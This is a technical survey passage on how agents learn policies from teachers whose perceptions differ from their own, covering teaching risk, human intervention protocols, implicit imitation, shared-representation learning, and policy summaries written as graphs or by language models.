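The condition means that the two policies look almost the same in the learner's features. The theorem then limits the difference in true reward to the sum of two terms. The first term accounts for the imperfect match, and dividing by σ(A), the smallest factor by which A scales a visible difference, converts a difference in the learner's features back into one in the teacher's. The second term is the teaching risk multiplied by diam μ(Π), the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies.

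Haug and colleagues prove this by splitting μ(π_T) − μ(π_L) into a part that the learner can see and a part hidden from it. The visible part is shorter than ε / σ(A). Since w* has length 1, this part can change the reward by no more than its own length. The hidden part is no longer than the whole difference, which is at most diam μ(Π). By the definition of teaching risk, it changes the reward by at most ρ times its length. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

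A learner therefore needs only the distinctions on which the reward depends, not its teacher's representation. In the five-cell example, the reward rises evenly from left to right, so a learner whose single feature is its signed distance from the middle has a teaching risk of 0, even though the teacher uses five features. On the coloured grid, an agent without a feature for position has a teaching risk of 0 as long as the reward depends only on colour.

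A learner without the right distinctions may also mistake good teaching for bad. If the learner sees only the middle cell, the only reward it can express that explains the best policy is one that is the same everywhere. If the middle cell had a positive reward, the teacher would return to it. If it had a negative reward, a teacher who started on the left would stay there instead of crossing it. Haug and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the teaching risk is above 0, assuming that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In the five-cell example the set has corners, and the problem disappears once cell 5 is visible, because going right is then the best policy for a learner that values cell 5. The teaching risk is still 0.77.

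### How informative is the limit?

With only the middle cell visible, Theorem 1 gives a realistic bound for the five-cell example. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own features, its long-run loss is at most 1.58 per step on the original reward scale, and the mirror-image policy loses 1.5. Once cell 5 is visible, the bound is still 1.22, but the learner loses nothing after seeing the best policy, because it can match that policy's visits to cell 5 only by always going right. The cautious demonstration is now the riskier one, because the learner still cannot tell alternating between cells 3 and 4 from alternating between cells 2 and 3.

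The teaching risk also does not account for what the learner can deduce. A learner that sees only cells 1 to 4 has a risk of 0.63, but it loses nothing, because it can deduce that it is in cell 5 when it is in none of the others.

Haug and colleagues compared risk with performance on a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks of four tiles. Each block was a feature with a random weight in the reward. The learners had between 1 and 100 features, each a random combination of the true ones, with five learners for each number of features. Every learner tried to match the feature totals of an optimal policy, as measured in the learner's own representation.

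Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theorem would suggest. But learners often did consistently well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call their limit "overly conservative in general". A low teaching risk is therefore good evidence that a learner will do well, but a learner with a high risk may do well or badly. Learners with a high risk did better when later rewards counted for almost as much as immediate ones, because they then had time to reach a distant rewarding block and did not need to recognise the nearest one.

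The learners in this experiment were programs with random features. Engineers usually choose features because they expect them to matter, so the relationship between risk and performance may differ for real robots.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a robot carrying coffee does harm only when it tips the cup over a laptop. One policy tips the cup over the laptop in half of all steps and holds it upright elsewhere in the rest. Another tips it elsewhere in half of all steps and holds it upright over the laptop in the rest. A learner that adds up tipping and being over the laptop as separate features gets the same totals for both policies. But if the reward is −1 for each harmful step and 0 for every other step, the first policy averages −0.5 per step and the second averages 0.

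A designer can make the reward a weighted sum again by adding a feature for the combination, and the teaching risk is then correctly 1 for a learner that lacks that feature. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. Haug and colleagues left other kinds of reward to later work, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still models the reward as a weighted sum over a list of candidate features.

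The teacher must also know w* and A to calculate the risk. But people often teach by demonstration because they cannot write down w*, and a neural network's encoding of a camera image is rarely a simple matrix. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh et al., 2019) studies a related problem, in which the learner has its own preferences. A robot teaching a vegetarian to cook roast chicken would face this problem. Demonstrating the best policy can again be a poor choice, because the learner's closest acceptable imitation may earn less reward than another policy it would have accepted. A teacher who knows the learner's limits can choose a better demonstration, but one with neither that knowledge nor feedback from the learner can generally do no better than ignore the limits. A teacher who does not know which features the learner lacks faces a similar difficulty.

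Theorem 1 applies only once the learner has matched the teacher in the learner's own features. The learner in the five-cell example can do this because it can identify its cell when it moves. If a learner cannot distinguish two states even when choosing its actions, it may never match the teacher closely, and it then also makes the errors of direct copying.

The theorem does not require the teacher to be good at the task, because it compares the learner with whatever policy the teacher demonstrated. This no longer protects a learner that uses the inferred reward to plan somewhere new. Such a learner depends on a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, for example that they always choose the best action, or do so with occasional random errors. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very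 slight error in this model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

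## How can a human's policy be extracted without identical state representations?

Policy extraction means recovering a person's policy from demonstrations, advice, corrections or answers to questions. A method cannot work with people if it requires the agent to represent every state exactly as the person does, although extraction would be simplest that way because each lesson would mean the same to both.

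Researchers cannot observe a person's representation directly. They can ask people what they noticed or infer it from what they do, but different representations can produce the same behaviour. For example, a driver who slows down for children and one who slows down for short pedestrians act alike until they meet a short adult. Even a complete description of a driver's representation would be of little use to a car that lacks the driver's senses, and instruction cannot make a person perceive a street as a laser scanner does. If a method requires identical representations, nobody can meet that requirement or check whether it has been met.

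The condition is also stricter than necessary. The agent has to arrive at the person's choices, and it can do so by a different route as long as its own observations settle what the person would do. For that, the two need to share only three things:

- *Reference to the same events.* The learner has to know which moment a lesson is about. If a passenger shouts "brake" two seconds late, the car may connect the advice with the wrong state.
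- *A correspondence between actions or their outcomes.* A driver presses a pedal and a car sets a brake pressure, but both slow the car down. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, describes robots that learn from a video of a person doing a task. The robot first tries to copy the person's movements, which fails because its arm moves differently. It then tries variations until the objects move as they did in the video.
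- *The distinctions that matter to the task.* If the right action differs between two situations, the learner must be able to tell them apart. It does not matter if the person recognises a face where the learner registers a pattern of pixels.

Five kinds of method work without identical representations, and they require different things of the teacher and the learner. One example shows where each fails.

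### A driver who watches pedestrians' eyes

A driver is teaching a car to pass pedestrians who stand at the kerb. Seven in ten pedestrians are watching the car, and the driver carries on. The other three are looking at their phones and might step out, so the driver stops. The car's sensors detect where pedestrians stand but not where they look, so the car represents both situations as the same state.

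Suppose stopping carries a penalty of 1 for lost time, and driving past a distracted pedestrian at full speed carries an average penalty of 20 because of the danger. The car could also creep past at walking pace, which carries a penalty of 0.5 and is safe whether or not the pedestrian is distracted. The driver never creeps, because the driver can tell at a glance whether to stop.

| Policy | Average cost per pedestrian |
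|---|---|
| Stop only for distracted pedestrians, like the driver | 0.3 |
| Creep past everyone | 0.5 |
| Stop for everyone | 1 |
| Stop for three in ten at random | 4.5 |
| Drive on past everyone | 6 |

A car that learns from recordings in the standard way will stop for three in ten people at random. With no information about gaze, its best option is to creep past everyone, which the driver never demonstrates.

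### Advice on the spot

A person can correct an agent while it acts, without describing the state. The person judges the situation in human terms, and the agent links the correction to its own representation of that moment. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) generalize this in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* by placing a *protocol program* between the agent and its environment. The program can change the actions the agent sends out and the states and rewards it receives. The person works only through this program and doesn't need to know how the agent learns or represents states.

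The program can block dangerous actions. In a grid with pits of lava, reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and falling into lava brings −200. If the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move and reports that the agent is still in the same place and has received a reward of −200 or less. This makes the agent less likely to try the move again. The program also stores the state and the action, so it can block the same mistake later without the person's help.

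The person does not need exact knowledge of the task. Suppose each of the person's Q-value estimates is within β of the true value, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. If β = 1 and the estimates are 8 for stopping, 7 for creeping and 3 for driving on, the program blocks only driving on. The rule never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate can be at most β too low and the highest estimate at most β too high.

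The rule can still allow an action that is 4β worse than the best. For example, if β is 1, an action with an estimate of 6 may have a true value of 5, while one with an estimate of 8 may have a true value of 9. Abel and colleagues state this limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers one action at a time. An agent that made such a mistake at every step could lose more than 4β.

They tested blocking on two simple tasks, using a program in place of the person. In a version of the game Catcher with a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast, an unprotected agent had almost learned to avoid the penalty after 400,000 actions, but its total result by then was about five times worse than a protected agent's. In a taxi simulation, the program stopped the agent from dropping its passenger anywhere but the destination. This helped two quite different learning algorithms without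 requiring changes to either.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this scheme, the agent cannot ask the person informative questions, and the person cannot choose the most useful advice without knowing what the agent already knows or how it represents states. Their analysis also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but the car observes only part of it.

With the driver as supervisor, the car is safe at first because the driver blocks it from passing a distracted pedestrian, even though its sensors can't detect the distraction. If each block brings a penalty of 20, the car loses an average of 6 by driving on, so a car that learns from rewards will eventually creep past everyone. If the program takes over the blocking and has only the car's sensors, it will have to treat all pedestrians at the kerb alike. Either way, the car's policy will be cautious but will differ from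 the driver's.

The driver could also use the program to supply the missing feature, for instance by pressing a button whenever a pedestrian looks away. The car could then learn the driver's policy, but it would need the button to follow it. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn to generate such features itself by the time the person stops providing them, but a car could not learn to detect gaze if its sensors picked up no trace of it.

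Timing is also a problem on a real road. Nobody can return a fast-moving car to an earlier position, so the driver has to step in some time before the dangerous moment.

### Watching what the teacher's actions achieve

An agent can also learn from someone who is not trying to teach. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, have a learner watch a more experienced agent, the *mentor*, and record how the state changes. The learner does not observe the mentor's actions, and the mentor may have a different goal. The learner does need to know its own reward for every state. It estimates the value of a state s as

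V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ maxₐ Σ P(t | s, a) V(t), Σ Pₘ(t | s) V(t) }.

R(s) is the learner's reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P(t | s, a) is the learner's estimate of the chance that its action a leads to state t, and Pₘ(t | s) is how often the mentor went from s to t. The sums run over all states t. The equation is standard in reinforcement learning except for the last term, which adds the value of doing whatever the mentor did, judged by the learner's own reward.

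Suppose a learner on a grid is in a cell where it has never acted. It assumes that any move is equally likely to take it to each of the eight surrounding cells or leave it where it is. If one of these nine cells is worth 9 and the others nothing, the learner values every move at 1, leaving aside R and γ. If the mentor went from here to the valuable cell nine times out of ten, the mentor's unknown action is worth 8.1. This higher value leads the learner to return to the cell, where it can try its own moves until it finds the one with that effect.

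To account for limited evidence, the learner also lowers each estimate by a margin for uncertainty. It ignores the mentor if the estimate from its own experience is then higher.

In a 25-by-25 maze with a shortest route of 133 steps, a learner with a mentor could reach the goal reliably after about 20,000 steps, while one without a mentor needed about 200,000. The mentor also helped when its start and goal differed from the learner's. In another maze, the learner found a long way round by itself, then discovered a risky shortcut because the mentor's route ran through it. The shortcut nearly doubled how often the learner reached the goal.

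Differences in ability are harder to deal with. Price and Boutilier paired a mentor that moved north, east, south and west with a learner that could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. To copy a step east, the learner had to go north-east and then south. At first it got stuck, because it kept returning to places where the mentor's step looked valuable but none of its own moves had the same effect. Price and Boutilier therefore added a test that compares the effect of the mentor's action with the effect of each of the learner's, and discards the mentor's example where none match.

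This test sometimes discards too much. In one task, the mentor crossed a river three cells wide, where each step carried a penalty of 0.2, to reach a goal with a reward of 1. The learner could not copy the mentor's step into the river, so it stopped using the mentor's example and avoided the river from then on. A further procedure, *k-step repair*, has the learner search near a step it cannot copy for a short detour that rejoins the mentor's path. With detours of up to three steps, the learner found a way across and soon reached the goal regularly. A learner without a mentor found the goal in only one of ten runs.

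In implicit imitation, the learner describes the mentor's behavior in terms of its own states, so it never uses the mentor's representation. The learner and mentor need not share actions or goals, but the learner must be able to tell which of its own states the mentor is in. Price and Boutilier assume that the mentor's states correspond one to one to the learner's, and that the learner observes the mentor's state completely.

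It therefore fails in the driver example. In what the car represents as a single state, the driver stops three times in ten and otherwise gets past safely. The average cost is 0.3, so the car infers that one of its own actions must be that good. None is, because driving on without regard to gaze sometimes causes an accident. After enough attempts the test will detect this and discard the driver's example, and the car will have to learn by trial and error, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

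### Giving the learner the missing features

The methods so far leave the learner's representation as it is, but Haug and colleagues propose extending it. They measure the danger by the teaching risk, which is the largest effect that a change the learner cannot see can have on the reward. A teacher can lower this risk by giving the learner another feature. This could mean pointing out a quantity that a person had overlooked or installing a sensor in a car.

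If the teacher could provide any feature at all, it could provide the reward itself, and the risk would fall to zero at once. Haug and colleagues assume instead a fixed list of *teachable features*, because sensors cost money and people can only grasp fairly simple quantities. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds:

1. For each feature on the list that the learner still lacks, calculate the teaching risk that would remain if the learner had it.
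2. Give the learner the feature that leaves the lowest risk.
3. Have the learner find a policy that matches the teacher's demonstrations in all the features it now has.

In the driver example, the reward is −20 for each fast pass in front of a distracted pedestrian and −1 for each unit of delay, where a stop counts as one unit and creeping past as half a unit. The car can measure only the delay. Its teaching risk is 20 / √(20² + 1²), or about 0.999, because it cannot measure the feature that has nearly all the weight in the reward. The car may match the driver's average delay of 0.3 by stopping for three pedestrians in ten at random.

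A camera that recognises gaze would let the car count the dangerous passes, so the risk would fall to 0 and the car could learn the driver's actual policy. A cheaper sensor might give a signal made up of 0.8 times the count of dangerous passes and 0.6 times something irrelevant, which would leave a risk of 0.6. A more accurate speedometer would leave a risk of 0.999. TRGREEDY would choose the gaze camera if it was available, and otherwise the cheaper sensor.

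Haug and colleagues compared three ways of choosing features in 100 experiments. Each experiment used a new 20-by-20 grid of blocks, as in their test of the teaching risk, and a new list of 70 random features. TRGREEDY clearly outperformed random choice. A third method simulated the learner's training with every remaining feature and chose the one that led to the best performance. It did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know exactly how the learner learns.

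In another 100 experiments, on a smaller grid with a few very good and very bad blocks, TRGREEDY usually began with a feature for one of those blocks. This is sensible because a learner loses little by confusing blocks that hardly affect the reward.

These teachers and learners were programs. A human driver usually could not calculate the teaching risk, but could still realise that a car without a camera cannot detect where a pedestrian is looking.

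### Finding what two views have in common

If nobody can list the features, a program may be able to learn what the teacher's and learner's observations have in common. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, divide each observation into a common part c and a private part p:

o_T = [c, p_T] for the teacher, and o_L = [c, p_L] for the learner.

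The method needs *paired observations*, which are records of what each party observed in the same state. Two neural networks turn these observations into codes, z_T and z_L, which are lists of numbers. Training makes the codes from the same moment similar and those from different moments dissimilar, an approach known as contrastive learning. For moment i, it minimises

−log [ exp(z_T,i · z_L,i / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z_T,i · z_L,j / τ) ],

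where the dot product measures similarity, the sum runs over all moments in a batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. A matching term does the same from the learner's side.

For example, suppose a batch has three moments and τ = 0.2. If the teacher's code has a similarity of 0.9 to the learner's code from the same moment and 0.1 to each of the other two, the loss is 0.04. If the similarity to the matching code drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.24.

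This procedure tends to remove information that only one party observes. The car does not observe gaze, so its code is the same whether a pedestrian at a given spot is looking at the car or at a phone. If the teacher's code changed with gaze, it would differ from the car's code in at least one of the two cases, and the loss would rise. The pedestrian's position stays in the code because both parties observe it and it helps distinguish one moment from another.

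Finding the common part is therefore not enough in the driver example. The shared code does not include gaze, so the recorded actions still conflict, and a car that copies them will still stop at random. The code helps only if the teacher's policy also changes.

Mammadov and colleagues do change it. Their teacher is a program that learns the task by trial and error, using only the shared code. The learner then uses the same policy with codes from its own observations. They tested this on two simulated tasks. One is the grid with obstacles, where the learner sees only the tiles in front of it. In the other, the agent collects five boxes in a room 15 metres square. The teacher knows where the boxes are, while the learner sees only images from a camera that it has to turn.

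| Training method | Learner's success: obstacles | Learner's success: boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an ordinary teacher | 19% | 47% |
| Shared code, full method | 100% | 98% |
| Without the alignment objective | 91% | 73% |
| Without the stability objective | 78% | 95% |

The last two rows describe terms added to the contrastive loss. The alignment objective directly increases the similarity of matching codes, because even a small difference between them can make the policy choose a different action. The stability objective limits how much the policy's output changes when the codes change, so that the teacher does not have to keep relearning what the codes mean.

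### Changing what the teacher does

In RAIL, a later paper with the same core method, Mammadov and colleagues examine more closely how the teacher's policy changes. On the grid with obstacles, an ordinary teacher has no reason to turn because it sees all the tiles around it. A teacher that has only the shared code loses sight of an obstacle whenever the learner would, so it has to turn and look before it moves, as the learner must.

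The training repeats three steps:

1. The teacher acts on the shared code, and the program records what both parties would observe in each state.
2. With the policy fixed, the program improves the codes.
3. With the codes fixed, the program improves the policy from the rewards.

The codes have to stay fixed in the third step. Otherwise, training for higher rewards brings the teacher's private information back into its code. When Mammadov and colleagues let the codes change, the learner's success rate fell from 100 to 28 per cent in a task where it had to find one of four corners, and from 100 to 18 per cent on the grid with obstacles.

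They compared RAIL with other methods on four tasks: these two, the boxes, and a simulated running robot. For the robot, the teacher knows the positions and speeds of all the joints, but the learner sees only the right half of each image. One of the other methods, SITT, trains teacher and learner together and penalises the teacher for actions that the learner cannot imitate. The table gives success rates for the first three tasks and a score, based mainly on speed, for the robot.

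| Task | SITT: teacher | SITT: learner | Learner from rewards only | RAIL: teacher | RAIL: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the corner | 93% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossing the obstacles | 95% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collecting boxes | 93% | 49% | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Running | 963 | 721 | 1,824 | 2,628 | 2,510 |

In the two grid tasks, a learner without a teacher did just as well as one trained with RAIL. A teacher helped only in the other two tasks, where the learner works from images. Some of RAIL's lead in the running task may have little to do with matching the two views, because an ordinary teacher with full information scored only 2,187 there, less than RAIL's restricted teacher. Training was also unstable for the ordinary teacher and for the learner trained only on rewards, so the researchers had to make both learn more slowly.

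A separate test supports the explanation that RAIL removes private information. The researchers trained small networks to read information out of the teacher's code in the corner task. The networks found the agent's position, which both parties observe, every time. They identified the target corner, which only the teacher knows, in 25.4 per cent of cases, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

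The shared code could also be reused for new tasks. After training on one task, Mammadov and colleagues froze the codes and taught the teacher another, such as going to the middle of a side instead of a corner, using only the teacher's observations. The learner then succeeded in 100, 100 and 83 per cent of runs on modified versions of the grid tasks and the boxes task, about the same as after full training on the new task.

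The teachers in both papers are all trained programs, not people. Engineers can retrain a program from scratch on a restricted code, but they cannot do that with a human driver. They would also need a record of what the driver perceives at each moment. A head-mounted camera with an eye tracker could supply part of that record, although what a person looks at can differ from what they notice.

If a program took the driver's place, RAIL would probably produce a policy of creeping past everyone. The car could follow this policy safely at a cost of 0.5, compared with the driver's 0.3. But this would replace the driver's policy instead of extracting it. Human drivers might get a similar result by driving as if they couldn't see pedestrians' faces, if people can ignore something so noticeable. Mammadov and colleagues did not test this, and they do not guarantee that a learner can always follow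 the policy their method produces.

### Can the learner find out what it is missing?

An engineer can install a gaze camera only after someone realises that gaze matters, and the data may never reveal this. In the car's records, the driver stops in three out of ten cases that look the same. A driver who decided by rolling a ten-sided die would leave the same records, and so would one who meant to stop every time but was often distracted. No analysis of these records alone can distinguish a missing feature from chance or carelessness.

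The records may not even contain a conflict. If every distracted pedestrian in them stood at a bus stop, and no attentive pedestrian did, the car would learn to stop at bus stops. Its predictions would be correct until it met a distracted pedestrian somewhere else.

The objection is correct about records of the car's states and the driver's actions, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. In a simulator, researchers can compare the teacher's observations with the learner's, as Mammadov and colleagues do in both papers. When the teacher is human, the obvious source is that person, but most of these methods have no way to ask them. Implicit imitation assumes that the mentor and learner do not communicate. A protocol program lets the person intervene but gives the agent no way to ask useful questions. TRGREEDY starts from a known reward and a known list of features. A person's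 answers could help supply both, but the algorithm has no step for obtaining those answers.

Some robots let people indicate what matters, as in *CIVIL*, where people point out the relevant objects with words and markers. Losey and his group also build robots that show what they have learned and where they are still unsure, so that the teacher can concentrate on the gaps. To combine different kinds of input, the group treats each one as a choice. A correction, a drawing or a preference between two movements shows that the person favoured one option over others, whatever representation lay behind the choice.

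Such a robot can use only what its sensors detect. If the driver explains that a pedestrian was looking at her phone, the car has no feature that corresponds to this. An engineer who hears the explanation can add gaze to the list of teachable features, then use TRGREEDY to compare sensors that might capture it.

The car's records can at least help an engineer decide what to ask the driver. The engineer could pick two moments that the car represents identically but in which the driver acted differently, play the driver a video of each, and ask what the difference was. This would work for gaze if the driver knows why they stopped. It would not help with the bus stops, because the records contain no such pair until the driver meets a distracted pedestrian somewhere else.

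## How can a summary describe behaviour in terms its viewer uses?

A video shows everything on the screen, so the viewer has to guess which parts of the scene the agent responded to. On the grid of coloured tiles, the blue tile is at the centre, so a clip of the agent walking to it doesn't show whether the agent responded to the tile's colour or its position. Some methods try to spare viewers this guess by turning the policy into a labelled diagram or a written description. To do this, they have to translate a policy that depends on the agent's features into features the viewer uses.

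### Grouping the states that an agent treats alike

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) represent a policy as an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent's next action will take it from one group to another. Someone who finds the current state in the graph can see what the agent will do now and follow the arrows to see what it will probably do later.

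Ideally, two states belong together if the agent would take the same actions from both, now and at every later step. Checking this directly is usually too expensive, so Topin and Veloso rely on the value of a state, which is the total future reward the agent expects from it. Their algorithm uses yes-or-no features and works as follows:

1. Collect records of states, actions and next states, for instance from training, and discard those in which the finished agent would act differently.
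2. Put all states with the same action in one group.
3. In each group, calculate how much each feature affects the value.
4. Find the feature with the largest effect in any group, and split that group by it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no effect exceeds a chosen limit.
6. Count how often the records lead from each group to each other group.

The effect of a feature in a group is

I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ p₁),

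where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. On the coloured grid, the agent steps right from both left-hand corners, which are worth 9 each, and from the tile between them, which is worth 10. Only the tile between them has blue on its right. The size of the effect is 1 × √(2/3 × 1/3) = 0.47, so the algorithm separates this tile from the corners if the limit is lower than that.

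A state belongs to a group exactly when it shares the group's action and has the right values for the features used in the splits, so a supervisor can see which features are supposed to matter in a given state. Topin and Veloso tested this on an invented manufacturing task, in which making one item can use up others. In one of their graphs, a group consisted of all states in which items 2 and 3 were present, and the agent's action there was to make item 1. Making item 1 required items 2 and 3, so the graph reflected a real rule of the task.

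With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. The algorithm correctly classified features as relevant or irrelevant more than 93 per cent of the time when given records from a tenth of the states in which the task was unfinished, and 98.7 per cent of the time when given records from four fifths of those states. The graph also predicted later actions consistently well when the outcomes of actions were certain, but when they were partly random, its accuracy fell steadily the further ahead it predicted. The graphs stayed small, growing more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion.

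The task suited the method, because its features were already yes-or-no and the researchers could calculate the values exactly. The algorithm can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a key and a door are each equally likely to be red or green, and a state is worth 10 if their colours match and 0 if they differ. The average value is 5 for either colour of key and for either colour of door, so both features have an effect of 0 and the algorithm leaves the group undivided.

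### Adding words to the graph

The nodes in these graphs show only a number and an action. The CAPS method (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) labels them with sentences built from *predicates*, statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the car is moving fast". Users supply the predicates.

CAPS first records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar ones. Its clustering algorithm scatters artificial data points evenly among the real ones and learns a decision tree that separates the two. Regions where real points are dense become groups, and cutting the tree at a lower height merges them into fewer, larger groups. CAPS picks the height with the lowest total of

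ζ + H + α · (number of groups).

Here ζ measures how far the value of each group differs from the value that its arrows imply, H is the average entropy of the agent's actions within a group, and α is a penalty for each extra group. (As printed, the formula for the implied value leaves out the reward for the step itself. A corner of the coloured grid is worth 9, but the formula would put it at 10, because the agent's next tile is worth 10. A correct graph would therefore be marked as slightly wrong.)

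The coloured grid shows what a small graph gains and loses. Topin and Veloso's algorithm would make six groups out of the eight tiles on which the agent acts, which hardly shortens the policy. A coarser graph could have three groups:

| Group | Tiles | Agent's actions | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blue beside it | The four corners | Right 50%, left 50% | Blue beside it |
| Blue beside it | The other four outer tiles | Up, down, left and right 25% each | On blue |
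| On blue | The centre | None, the run ends | – |

The arrows are right, since the agent always goes from a corner to a tile beside blue and then on to blue. But the actions look random. Someone who guessed one action for each group would get three of the eight moves right, two from the four corners and one from the four tiles beside blue. If the actions were described as "step sideways" and "step on to blue", they could predict all eight moves from the same three groups. The words used for actions therefore matter as much as the words used for states, but the predicates in CAPS describe only states.

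To label a group, CAPS keeps the predicates that are true in more than a chosen share of its states. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah kept only predicates that were true in every state of a group, and for some groups it found none. CAPS joins two predicates with "and" if they can both be true at once and tend to occur together in the group, and otherwise with "or". For one group in a task where a cart balances a pole, the earlier method gives the label "Pole is not falling left and cart is moving right", while CAPS describes the pole as "either stabilizing to the right or standing up".

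The threshold can also leave important features out of a label. In the three-group graph, "red beside it" is true of two of the four corners, and "on red" is true of one of the four tiles beside blue. With a threshold of 60 per cent, neither label would mention red, although only red can seriously harm the agent. CAPS partly compensates for this by outlining the groups in which the agent is most certain of its action, an extension of Huang and colleagues' critical states.

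### Can people read the graphs?

McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS on Mountain Car, a task in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The car's engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build speed. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw a picture of the car at one moment, with either no graph or one of three kinds. They had to find the group in the graph that matched the picture and, after learning the right answer, predict the car's next action.

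| Graph | People | Right group | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Numbered groups, by Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Groups with images, by a method of Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Groups with sentences, by CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures, 80 per cent for CAPS and 10 per cent for the next best method, cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest. Over all responses, the figures are 70 and 16 per cent, still a large difference. People without a graph scored far below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three actions, presumably because most expected the car to accelerate towards the flag.

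The study shows that people need some way to recognise a group before they can use a graph. It is weaker evidence on whether CAPS forms better groups than the other methods, because nobody saw the other graphs with sentences added. It also used only three pictures from one task, which the researchers chose because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of the method that lets users ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. This version gives each group two numbers, the steps the agent still needs and the probability that it will fail. One group in the Mountain Car graph is labelled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". The agent never accelerates there, needs 47 more steps on average and has no chance of failing.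 For critical groups, the program can force a different action, let the agent carry on, and show how the two numbers change.

Liu and colleagues had about 50 students rate their confidence in understanding the agent before and after using this version. The abstract reports that 68.2 per cent became more confident, but the detailed results give 47.7 per cent for Mountain Car and 29.4 per cent for a simple grid. Confidence fell for 18.2 per cent on Mountain Car and 19.6 per cent on the grid. On the grid, 31 of the 51 students had started at the highest rating, so their ratings could not rise. The study had no comparison group, so the gains may come from the graph or from practice rather than the what-if questions.

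### Having a language model write the summary

With a graph, the viewer still has to work out the overall strategy from the nodes and arrows. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gives this job to a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can write and summarise. An expanded version appeared as *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026).

The method, SySLLM, has five steps:

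1. Run the agent, typically for 50 episodes, and record what it observes and does.
2. Translate every observation and action into text with a *captioner*, a set of hand-written rules. A caption might say that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left.
3. Give the language model these records along with the rewards, a description of the task and its goal, and a list of things to look for, such as recurring patterns, inconsistencies and the agent's field of vision.
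4. If the records are too long for the model to read at once, have it summarise them in parts and then summarise the summaries.
5. Generate several summaries, ten in the 2025 experiments, and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Pick the summary whose distance from the average is in the middle of the ranking.

Summaries tend to be general when they are close to the average and specific when they are far from it, so the last step is meant to balance the two. It also makes an outlier less likely to be chosen, though it cannot remove a mistake that most of the candidates share.

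Admoni and colleagues applied the method to nine agents. Seven of them acted in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with tasks such as unlocking a door, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, avoiding moving balls and opening doors in the right order. Three of these agents were given the door-unlocking task. One had a wide view, one saw only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random. The other two of the nine agents played Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. One collected resources and the other acted at random.

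The summaries reflected real differences in the agents' behaviour. The summary for the short-sighted agent described it as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle. The summary for the random agent in the same task described unstructured behaviour, such as picking up keys and dropping them unused. A model relying only on the task description could not have distinguished these agents.

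### Checking for invented claims

Language models can write fluent statements that have no basis in their input. To see how often this happened, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent's behaviour and write their own summaries, following the same instructions as the model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

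On average over eight agents, the model's summaries covered 84.0 per cent of the experts' claims. Coverage ranged from 68.7 per cent for the wide-view agent that unlocked doors to 93.1 per cent for the resource collector in Crafter. The experts also judged the model's claims that they had not made themselves. With these included, 83.9 per cent of the model's claims were correct, ranging from 76.9 per cent for the agent that avoids moving balls to 92.9 per cent for the random agent in Crafter. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent often checked for walls on the tiles next to it.

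These scores are encouraging, but an expert who has watched two minutes of video can hardly verify a statement about patterns across 50 episodes. It may also be easier to accept a plausible claim than to think of one. The full summary of the wide-view agent, printed in the 2025 paper, contains errors that simple checks would catch. It refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers recorded 50; 70 was the maximum number of steps per episode given in the model's instructions. It also attributes a "limited perception range" to the agent and describes its decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". The summary of the short-sighted agent contains the same claim about its field of vision in almost the same words. The researchers had instructed the model to work out what each agent could see, but it gave much the same answer for two agents whose fields of vision differed.

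The researchers also compare claims with performance figures. For example, they compare the claim that the wide-view agent turns towards the nearest key or door with its 93 per cent success rate and average of about 20 steps. Those figures show that the agent is competent, but an agent following a different efficient rule could achieve them too. A direct check would count how often the wide-view agent turned towards the nearest object when a farther one was also in view.

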